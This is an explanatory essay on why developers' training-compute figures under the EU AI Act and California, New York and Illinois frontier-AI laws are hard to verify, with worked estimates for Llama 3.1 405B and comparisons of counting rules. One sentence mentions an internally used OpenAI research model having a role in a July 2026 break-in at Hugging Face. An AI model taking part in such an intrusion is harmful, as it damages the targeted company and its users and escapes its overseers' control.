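# Why companies' training-compute figures are hard to verify

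## Training compute and the rules that depend on it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois use it to identify models that need closer supervision. Once a model's training compute passes a fixed threshold, the company that trained it, called the developer, takes on extra duties, such as assessing severe risks and reporting accidents. The developer also calculates the model's training compute. Regulators do not measure it directly, and most of the records that could confirm or contradict the developer's figure belong to the developer.

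### What the number measures

The models these laws address are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure that engineers choose beforehand. In training, a computer runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the next attempt closer. Language models train mostly on text, and mostly by predicting the next piece of it. Developers usually begin with pre-training, one long run on broad data. Shorter stages follow, including fine-tuning (more training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training in which scores on the model's own attempts determine the adjustments).

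Nearly all of this work consists of multiplication and addition. Each such step on numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole training process. Computers can also work with whole numbers, which is why the American statutes refer to "integer or floating-point operations". Training compute is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). In the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo and colleagues compare compute to the distance a car has travelled. In this comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

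*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) works through an example with the A100, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. One chip running at that speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Current law sets limits at 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. About 530 of these chips would reach the lowest limit in a week, while ten thousand would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 and about a year to reach 10^26. Real runs take longer because no large group of chips works at its peak speed throughout.

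A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies.

### Why lawmakers chose it

Lawmakers care about dangerous capability, but nobody can test a model for that before the model exists. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available stand-in. Their argument starts from scaling laws, the observed regularities by which a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. Lower error tends to go with greater ability at practical tasks. A more able model could do more harm if someone misuses it or it misbehaves, and more people will rely on it.

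Pistillo and colleagues point out that prediction error falls smoothly as training compute increases, but real-world abilities change much less predictably. They give the example of arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3, where early versions scored close to zero and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored. Either way, a regulator can use a compute threshold to identify models that are probably among the more capable ones, but not to determine what a given model can do.

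The practical advantages are easier to defend. Training at this scale costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold excludes universities and small firms. A developer can also estimate its training compute before training starts, because it has to plan the run and pay for the chips. The obvious alternatives are available only later, since a regulator can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists and can count its users only after release. Heim and Koessler, like Pistillo and colleagues, therefore want to use the threshold as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, though critics dispute whether it suits even that purpose.

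Two further advantages on Heim and Koessler's list call for more caution. They argue that compute is hard to circumvent, since a developer that uses less of it will generally end up with a weaker model. That is persuasive for a company that really does use less, but it doesn't apply to one that uses the same amount and counts it differently. They also argue that outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out chips, could verify how much compute a developer used without learning its secrets, but current laws mostly do not use this option.

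Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure training compute, but they consider the exact details not critical because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. They are right when the aim is to follow the trend, since the 30% error that the European Commission's guidelines tolerate equals a little over two months of growth at that rate. But the same error can determine whether a law applies to a model close to a legal limit.

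### The rules and their triggers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect. It required companies to notify the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump rescinded it when he returned to office. The rules that now matter come from Europe and US states.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Applies from |
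|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text (indicative only) | Inform companies that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | 2 August 2025 |
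| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties if annual revenue also exceeds $500 million | All: transparency report, incident reports. Large developers: published safety framework, summaries of risks from internal use | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same two tests as California | As in California; large developers also file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two tests as California | As in New York; large developers also hire an independent auditor every year | 1 January 2027, with some duties later |

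The two European figures serve different purposes. The lower one comes from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) and helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the criterion as 10^23 FLOP combined with the ability to generate the kinds of output listed in the table. The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft had put the figure at 10^22. It also notes that a model above the threshold is not covered by the rules if it only transcribes speech, and that a model below it can be covered if it handles a wide enough range of tasks.

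The higher figure, 10^25, is in the act itself. A model above it counts as having "high-impact capabilities" and is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning risk of harm on a large scale. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 52*, the provider (the EU's term for the company that puts a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

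A third European figure applies to companies that modify someone else's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, as a rule of thumb, such a company becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure and the model carries systemic risk, it uses a third of 10^25 instead. This fallback covers cases where one company's legal position depends on a number that only another company has.

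California's definition, in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. A developer that has begun training a model and intends to exceed the limit already counts as a frontier developer. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A second test separates "large" frontier developers from the rest: revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including that of affiliated companies. Accountants already measure revenue under settled rules. For a company the size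 of the leading AI developers, only the compute test is likely to be in doubt.

New York and Illinois copied both tests. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and then, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), signed amendments that aligned it with California's law. The definitions in Public.Law's copy of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* match California's almost word for word. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms the two tests and the starting date. In the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded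 the final act, the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later, in January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' threshold definitions "materially identical", so any flaw in the definition affects all three laws.

### The company counts first

In the EU, the developer supplies both the training-compute figure and the evidence for it. Its notification under Article 52 must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The Commission may designate a model that nobody has notified, but only if it becomes aware of the model. A developer that puts its model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, has nothing to notify, so the procedure produces no documentation in the borderline cases where a second check would be most useful.

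The American states ask for less. SB 53 does not require a transparency report to state training compute. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments. A developer decides for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations, and outsiders first see that decision when it complies. A company that publishes no such report may be under the threshold, have miscounted, or be ignoring the law.

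The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large frontier developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contact persons. It need not give a compute figure, but the supervising office may prescribe further contents, so the office appears free to ask for one. The Illinois bill has nearly the same clause. It also requires the yearly audit, the strongest check in any of the three laws, but only of large frontier developers. A company that has concluded it is below 10^26 therefore does not have to hire an auditor to check that conclusion.

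California's legislators anticipated some of these problems. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. It must consider how far outsiders can check who is covered, with the aim of making the definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as a system that relies on companies to manage and disclose risks and gives government the means to verify their claims. The report still lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California has to make.

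Training-compute figures are even harder to verify for models that a company uses only internally, because without a public release, a regulator may not know that the model exists. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that such models may still fall under the AI Act. She raises the question because, according to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

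### Four separate questions

An argument over a declared figure, the number a developer reports or publishes, can be about four things. Suppose a developer in California declares that it trained its newest model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 5% under the limit.

The company itself may not know the exact figure. If its method can be wrong by 10% in either direction, the true value lies between about 8.6 × 10^25 and 10.5 × 10^25, so the company cannot say with confidence whether its model exceeds the limit. Better records and an agreed method would help.

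A developer may know its training compute to within a few per cent and still not publish the figure, as SB 53 permits. The remedy is a duty to report, since better measurement would not lead the developer to disclose what it already knows.

A model's training-compute total depends on which work it includes. Suppose the developer also spent 10^25 FLOP running an older model to generate training data for the new one. Including that work raises the total from 9.5 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, which is enough for the law to apply. Both totals are correct, and which one counts under the law depends on how one reads the statute.

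Even a perfect audit of a company's declared training run would not show whether the company also trained a second model that it has not mentioned. Suppose the company's chips could have performed 3 × 10^26 FLOP over the same months, and the declared run used roughly a third of that. The company may have used the rest to answer users' requests, run experiments or train the second model, or it may have left some chips idle. To find out, an auditor would have to examine how the company used all its other chips.

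Under any of the four rules, a company can report a wrong number, or none, without meaning to deceive, because developers estimate, records have gaps, and the rules leave terms undefined. According to Pistillo and colleagues, estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the laws also cover later stages. A developer that quotes the usual figure may therefore be accurately reporting a smaller quantity than the law requires. A company misreports when it gives a number it knows to be wrong or leaves out work it knows the rule includes. A company that chooses, from several defensible readings, the one that keeps it under the limit falls between innocent error and misreporting.

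SB 53 makes a similar distinction. It bans materially false or misleading statements but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban concerns catastrophic risk and compliance with the company's own safety framework, and it does not mention compute. With compute figures, outsiders would find it hard to tell an honest estimate from a convenient one. If the developer in the example later raised its figure by 7%, the correction would mean it had been covered all along, yet would still be well within ordinary error. To judge whether the original estimate was honest, a regulator would need to see how the company arrived at 9.5 × 10^25.

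## How a developer calculates its figure and what it may fail to record

A developer can calculate a model's training compute from the model's design or from the chips that trained it, and the European Commission's guidelines accept either method. Meta has published enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model for an outsider to try both. The results range from 3.8 × 10^25 to about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of almost a fifth, even though the model is unusually well documented.

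### Counting from the model's design

The architecture-based estimate multiplies the size of the model by the amount of data it processed:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given input. Before training, software cuts text into pieces called tokens, which average about four characters in Llama 3's English data.

The 6 is the number of operations performed per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. The computer multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. It then compares the prediction with the real next token and works back through the layers in the backward pass. Each parameter is now used in two calculations, each consisting of a multiplication and an addition. One determines how a change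 in the parameter would affect the error, and the other passes the error back to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore takes four operations, bringing the total to six.

Sometimes a developer freezes part of a model and trains only the rest. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) point out that a frozen parameter still requires four operations per token, because the computer skips only the calculation of how that parameter should change.

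Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15.6 trillion tokens. The product 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) is 3.79 × 10^25, and Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25 for pre-training.

The formula leaves out most of the computation in attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the tokens before it. This computation grows with the length of the input. Erben and colleagues report that a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple formula's result is about 6% too low.

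The dimensions in Meta's paper explain the difference. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and each represents a token as 16,384 numbers. Attention to one earlier token takes about 25 million operations across all the layers, counting the forward and backward passes. Meta used sequences of 8,192 tokens for most of the training, so a token had on average 4,096 others before it. Attention then adds about 10^11 operations per token, or 4%, to the 2.43 × 10^12 given by the simple formula. Near the end, Meta trained on about 800 billion tokens in sequences of up to 131,072 tokens, and at that maximum length attention adds two-thirds. Over the whole run, attention adds about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP if all the long sequences had the maximum length. This brings the total to 4.07 × 10^25, almost exactly the detailed figure.

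Even a detailed count depends on conventions about which operations to include. Nvidia, which makes the chips, puts the work for one 8,192-token sequence of this model at 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP. At that rate, 15.6 trillion tokens would take 4.13 × 10^25 FLOP, without allowing for the longer sequences. Nvidia's figure is close to the total when comparisons with later tokens are also counted, although the model does not use them.

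The Commission's guidelines recommend the simple formula for some "large" models, but their test for "large" appears to be a mistake. A model qualifies if it has significantly more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. For inputs of 131,072 tokens, one-twelfth is about 11,000, and every modern language model has far more parameters than that. Llama 3.1 405B therefore qualifies, even though its attention work at that length is substantial. The research behind the rule compares the input length with the width of the model's layers, which is 16,384 for Llama, and by that comparison the simple formula would be unsafe.

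The token count can also introduce errors. It has to include every pass over the data, so a developer cannot just use the size of its dataset. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a developer makes 164 passes over a dataset of 61 billion tokens, for about 10 trillion training tokens. A smaller uncertainty is whether the 15.6 trillion tokens in Meta's paper include the training on long sequences. The paper describes them in one place as a stage before long-sequence training, but elsewhere treats long-sequence training as part of pre-training. If the 800 billion long-sequence tokens were additional, the simple formula would give another 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5%.

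### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based estimate starts with the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that it achieves in useful training work. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card (a fact sheet released with a model) covering three sizes of Llama 3.1, combines the number of chips and the training time into a single figure, 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model. That equals 78 days with 16,384 chips running throughout. The chips were Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Converting the chip-hours to seconds and multiplying by this speed gives 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP, the most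 the chips could have done in that time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 41% utilisation for the main configuration with 16,384 chips, which gives an estimate of 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The lowest and highest utilisation values in the paper, 38% and 43%, would give 4.2 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B | Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple architecture formula | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
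| Detailed architecture count by Erben and colleagues | Simple formula plus the effect of input length | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia's count for 8,192-token sequences | 2.17 × 10^16 × 1.9 billion sequences | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, all hours productive | 1.10 × 10^26 × 41% | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, 10% of the time lost | 1.10 × 10^26 × 41% × 90% | 4.1 × 10^25 |

Lost time probably explains much of the gap. Meta measured 41% utilisation while training was running, but the chip-hours may also cover interruptions. Meta says that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training, and if the figure were exactly 90%, the hardware estimate would fall to 4.05 × 10^25. That agreement may be partly luck, because the model card does not say how much of the 30.84 million hours went into the shorter stages after pre-training. A total between 3.8 and 4.06 × 10^25 implies an average utilisation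 of only 35% to 37% over all the hours.

The hardware method can also depend on the architecture method. Nvidia's formula for utilisation divides the number of operations a training step should need, given the model's design, by the number the chips could have performed in the time the step took. A developer that puts this percentage into the hardware formula gets back the architecture count it started with. The hardware method adds information when the chip-hours come from a separate source, such as billing records, because it then includes lost time and repeated work.

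### Where the inputs go wrong

According to Erben and colleagues, utilisation in language-model training typically lies between 20% and 60%. Chips sit idle until data arrives from memory, and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. Someone who knew Meta's chip-hours but had to guess the utilisation within that range could estimate the total at anywhere from 2.2 × 10^25 to 6.6 × 10^25 operations.

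Meta's engineers could measure utilisation, but it varied: it was 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% with the longest sequences. Speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, because the chips slowed down in the midday heat. A developer also has to be sure which kind of utilisation its records show. Monitoring software often reports the share of time in which a chip was doing anything, and using that number in the formula would inflate the compute figure.

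When a model's training compute is close to a threshold, the assumed utilisation can determine whether the estimate exceeds it. The Commission's guidelines give the example of an image model that took 200,000 hours to train on A100 chips. They assume a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%, which gives 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the indicative limit for general-purpose models. At 45% utilisation, the same hours would give 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the limit. The guidelines give no reason for using 50%.

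A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits it uses to store each number. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Using the 8-bit speed for Llama's 16-bit run would double the estimate to 9 × 10^25. The guidelines count every operation equally regardless of format, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training can reach a threshold in half the time on the same chips. Many runs mix formats, but Erben and colleagues consider this manageable because large matrix multiplications account for nearly all the computation, and a developer can use the peak speed for the format in which it performs them.

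They also discuss BitNet, a design that stores most parameters in about one bit each and replaces multiplications with additions. They suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models. But they derive that number from energy savings, and using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations. The American statutes also count integer operations, so the same run could have quite different totals under EU and California rules.

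The architecture formula can produce the largest errors when applied to sparse models. In the most common kind, mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. If a model has one trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for any token, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, the correct calculation uses only the active parameters and gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold for systemic risk. Using all the parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, above both the European and American thresholds. The guidelines' short formula uses the total number of parameters, which is correct only for the dense models it covers. The developer knows the active parameter count, but an outsider who knows only the model's total size could be wrong by a factor of twenty.

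Some models reuse their parameters. Many image models, for example, apply the same parameters to each part of a picture. Developers of such models have to count operations in detail or estimate compute from the chips they used.

### The 30% margin

The guidelines let a provider use any method, as long as the provider's best judgement is that the result is accurate to within 30% "of the reported estimate". The Commission allows this because precise estimates are difficult, for example before training has finished.

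If a provider estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP with a 30 per cent margin of error, the true value may lie anywhere between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. The provider can therefore have followed the guidelines and still have a model above the threshold of 10^25. This can happen with any estimate from about 7.7 × 10^24 upwards. Conversely, a provider that reports 1.4 × 10^25 may have a model just below the threshold.

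If the 30% were a percentage of the true value, an estimate of 8 × 10^24 would be compatible with a true value of up to 1.14 × 10^25.

Under the guidelines, a provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to monitor its actual and expected compute closely, during training and for as long as the model exists, and notify the Commission if the total reaches the threshold or is going to. The guidelines do not call for adding a safety margin to the estimate. Providers should document their assumptions and uncertainties, so a company that stays below the threshold should still have a file explaining why, even though it does not have to send that file with a notification.

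Developers need to monitor a run closely because it can drift over the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so they reach 8 × 10^24 after 23 days and 10^25 after 29. If the developer has booked the chips for 23 days and plans to train for the whole period, raising utilisation from 40% to just over 50% takes the run past the threshold. If it has instead fixed the amount of data, higher utilisation shortens the run without changing the total compute.

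A provider that does notify reports its figure to two significant digits. Any figure between about 9.95 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25 therefore appears as 1.0 × 10^25, but this rounding matters little because the guidelines permit an error of 30%. That margin is reasonable for a forecast but harder to justify for a finished run on the company's own chips, and the guidelines do not distinguish between the two. California's definition contains no margin, so a developer there must decide how much uncertainty to accept when its figure is near 10^26.

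### What the records can miss

Both formulas depend on recording the right inputs for the right model. This is fairly easy for a single long run on dedicated chips, but harder when a chip does several jobs at once. Erben and colleagues note that current tools cannot measure utilisation separately for each process on a shared chip. If 16-bit training runs alongside 8-bit work for users, the log contains only one combined percentage, so the developer cannot tell how much of it was training or which peak speed applies. They recommend assuming the 8-bit speed for everything, which could double the figure for work done in 16 bits. A developer could also keep separate chips for the work it has to count, though this would be somewhat less efficient. Erben and colleagues expect such sharing to be rare in the largest training runs because memory is hard to divide, so the problem mainly affects smaller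 stages.

Very large clusters produce more records than anyone can read. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of Llama's pre-training, about one every three hours. Of the 419 that were unexpected, most were caused by faulty or suspect hardware. At 100,000 chips, Erben and colleagues expect a failure roughly every half hour. One reading per chip per minute would have produced about 1.8 billion entries for the Llama run alone. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators accept the average number of chips in use, their average utilisation and the total running time.

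A regulator that receives only averages can't trace the total back to individual machines, but it probably loses little accuracy. After a failure, training resumes from the last saved copy of the model, and the chips repeat the work they had done since then. The hardware method can count that work twice, while the architecture formula counts it once. However, the JRC study cites an estimate that failures lowered Llama's utilisation by only about 1%.

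Work that a developer buys from another company leaves a more serious gap. Many AI companies sell access to their models through an online interface, and a developer can use one of these models to produce training examples or score answers. The developer receives text and a bill but does not see the chips, and it usually does not know how many active parameters the model has. Generating text needs only the forward pass, which takes two operations per active parameter per token. One trillion tokens would take 10^23 FLOP from a model with 50 billion active parameters and 10^24 from one with 500 billion. If a rule counts this work, the developer has to get a number from its supplier or guess.

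Continuous training creates a different difficulty, because there is no final total to calculate. Some developers may be moving towards updating a model indefinitely instead of training it in separate runs. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and any later development by its provider counts as part of the same model. A model that starts at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and receives another 2.5 × 10^23 each month passes 10^25 in the ninth month, perhaps during a routine update. To notice, the company needs a running total for the model across all teams and versions, not separate totals for each project or quarter.

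Reinforcement learning may be the hardest stage to record. Much of the work is generating attempts to be scored. This is the same kind of computation as answering users, so a developer can do it on the chips that serve its customers, possibly far from the training cluster. The serving system's logs may record how much text the chips produced but not that some of it was for training a particular model.

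The missing part can be most of the stage's compute. Meta used a simpler version of this method for Llama, typically generating 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and keeping the best one for fine-tuning. Generating each answer takes two operations per parameter per token, so a full set of similar-length answers takes 20 to 60, while training once on the chosen answer takes six. Generation therefore accounts for between three-quarters and nine-tenths of these operations. If it ran outside the training cluster, a figure based on that cluster's hours would leave it out. A developer that included the serving hours but applied its training utilisation to them would overstate the operations, because chips usually run further below their peak when generating text.

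### How far careful accounts help

Erben and colleagues are not very worried about whether developers can produce a figure. They argue that compute is so expensive that any major developer will carefully track what it spends and how efficiently it uses its chips, which makes both estimates easy to produce internally. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million, so overlooking even 1% would mean losing track of about $600,000. Meta could also break down its chip-hours among the three Llama 3.1 models, with 1.46 million for the smallest, 7 million for the middle one and 30.84 million for the largest.

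This is an inference from incentives, however. The study acknowledges that developers reveal little about their internal processes and that it relies partly on informal conversations with their employees. Accounts also record spending, whereas the law concerns the number of operations. An hour on an H100 costs the same in 8-bit and 16-bit format, and at 20% or 60% utilisation, but the number of operations can differ several times over. Reinforcement learning on serving chips may be recorded as part of the cost of serving, and purchased text is recorded as an amount of money. A company can therefore know exactly what it spent on compute last year without having a FLOP total for a particular model.

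The effect of missing records depends on how much compute the unrecorded training stage used. Tülu 405B is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, and Erben and colleagues calculate that one of its later training stages took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training. Losing the records of that stage would make no practical difference. They also cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. If a developer's records missed half of that, its total would be 10% too low, which is well within the Commission's margin. If post-training made up half of the total and the records missed half of it, the figure would be 25% too low. The guidelines measure error against the reported figure, which makes this a 33% error and puts it outside the margin even if there are no other errors.

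The study's confidence therefore seems justified for a long pre-training run on a company's own chips, which has so far accounted for most of the compute in most models. It is less convincing for developers that put a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning, and the study says that definitive guidance on that kind of training requires more technical detail. It also recommends that developers supply a formula for each phase of training, linked to the records behind it. This would help most if developers set it up beforehand, because the work on a shared chip is hard to separate a year later.

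### When a developer knows

The EU's two-week deadline can start as soon as a provider learns that its model will reach the threshold. The guidelines expect the provider to estimate its compute before the large pre-training run begins. Erben and colleagues identify six "knowledge points" during development, with the company better informed at each one.

| Knowledge point | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
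|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Approximate model size, maximum available compute |
| 2. Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Structure of the model, rough number of parameters, amount of data |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design, estimates based on smaller runs |
| 4. Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips |
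| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| 6. End of training | Usually 2–6 months after the start | Final total |

They recommend the fourth point as the trigger because the developer then has a reliable estimate but has not yet used most of the compute. But if a company commits its chips three days before training and takes the full two weeks to notify the Commission, the Commission hears about the model eleven days into the run. Elsewhere, they place the final decision on compute three to four weeks before training, which would leave more time. They base these timelines on limited public information and expect them to vary between companies.

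How early a company can tell whether a run will cross the threshold also depends on how far the planned compute is from it, and a single trigger doesn't account for this. Meta chose the size of Llama 3.1 405B to suit a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, using experiments that each took no more than 10^22. By the third point at the latest, it knew that it was planning a run nearly four times the size of the later European threshold of 10^25. A company that plans to use 3 × 10^25 can be sure at the first point that it will cross that threshold, even if its plan might be wrong by a factor of two, because half of that amount would still be above 10^25. A company that plans to use 9 × 10^24 may still be unsure at the fourth point, and may find out only when training ends.

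The guidelines may require such a company to notify before training is complete if it can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. They attach no probability to that phrase, so a developer with a central estimate of 9 × 10^24 and an error of 30% in either direction could think there was a substantial chance of exceeding 10^25 and still conclude that it did not have to notify.

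Some projects do not pass through all six points. A developer that adds a large amount of reinforcement learning to an existing model already has its architecture and may need few scaling experiments, so it can start training soon after deciding to. Continuous training may have no single commitment of chips and no end. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty to notify should then begin when the provider commits to a training programme that it expects to exceed the threshold within a defined period, but they do not say how long the period should be. For the model that grows by 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a month from 8 × 10^24, the provider would have to notify at the outset if the period were a year, but not if it were six months.

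## Which computation counts towards a model's figure

A developer with perfect records still has to decide which work belongs in a model's total. Suppose it spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and fine-tuning a model and 10^24 on reinforcement learning. It spends another 2 × 10^24 using one of its older models to generate private training data for the new one. It had also spent 6 × 10^24 on training the older model and 3 × 10^24 on experimental versions that it abandoned. Depending on the standard the developer follows, the new model's training compute is 9 × 10^24 FLOP (only the model's own training), 1.1 × 10^25 (with data generation added) or 2 × 10^25 (with everything included). Only the lowest figure is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

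The annex to the European Commission's guidelines lists what a provider should count. The annex is not binding on providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, gives its recommendations in an *Issue Brief* (2024). Erben and colleagues propose their own rules in a study for the JRC. The last column of the table shows a broader rule, which counts all the computation a project used, whatever became of the work.

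| Type of work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Whole-project rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes, by implication | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, including generated attempts | Yes, including generated attempts | Not discussed separately | Yes |
| Synthetic data | Yes, unless publicly accessible | No, if other models could reuse it | Not discussed | Yes |
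| Teacher models | Running them, but not training them | Running them, if the output is specific to the new model; training them only if the models train together | Not discussed | Yes |
| Discarded branches | No | No | No | Yes |
| Safety-only work | Training yes, evaluations no | Training yes, evaluations no | Not discussed | Yes, unless exempted |
| Total in the example (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |

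The totals differ because the standards differ on which computation to count. The Commission counts computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues count computation that updated the final model's parameters or produced inputs that depended on the model's state at the time. The Frontier Model Forum gives no general test, but it leaves out abandoned versions because the final model does not explicitly include information from them.

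The Commission also uses two definitions. For a model without systemic risk, a provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates and compares the total with 10^23. To determine whether the model poses systemic risk, the provider has to use the cumulative total, which includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data. A company can therefore have two correct figures for the same model under the same guidelines.

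Sources also differ on how to treat small items. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring minor operations inside the model. Erben and colleagues would let a provider leave whole techniques out of detailed tracking if together they take less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. Reinforcement learning takes 11% in the example, so the provider could apparently report 8 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues defend the allowance by arguing that thresholds are meant to separate models that differ by a factor of ten. But it would also let a model with a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 fall below the limit.

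### Attempts that the model generates

Reinforcement learning shows why counting only parameter updates would be too narrow. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for one good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. A developer that counted only the training would have left out more than 99% of the computation.

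They would count the search because it produced positions suited to the program's strength at the time, which would have been much less useful for training a different program. The Commission's general rule gives the same result, since the games contributed to the program's ability. The Frontier Model Forum does not discuss this question. This omission mattered less for language models when almost all of their training compute went into pre-training.

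### Synthetic data

The clearest disagreement is over synthetic data, which is training data that another AI model produced. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, lists "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" as activities whose computation counts. Erben and colleagues would leave out most of the computation used to generate synthetic data, because generating text does not update the new model's parameters and a developer can reuse the text for other models, just as it can reuse text that people wrote. An auditor would also find it hard to tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic and which model wrote them. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the recital suggests otherwise, so their position is better read as a view of what the law should count.

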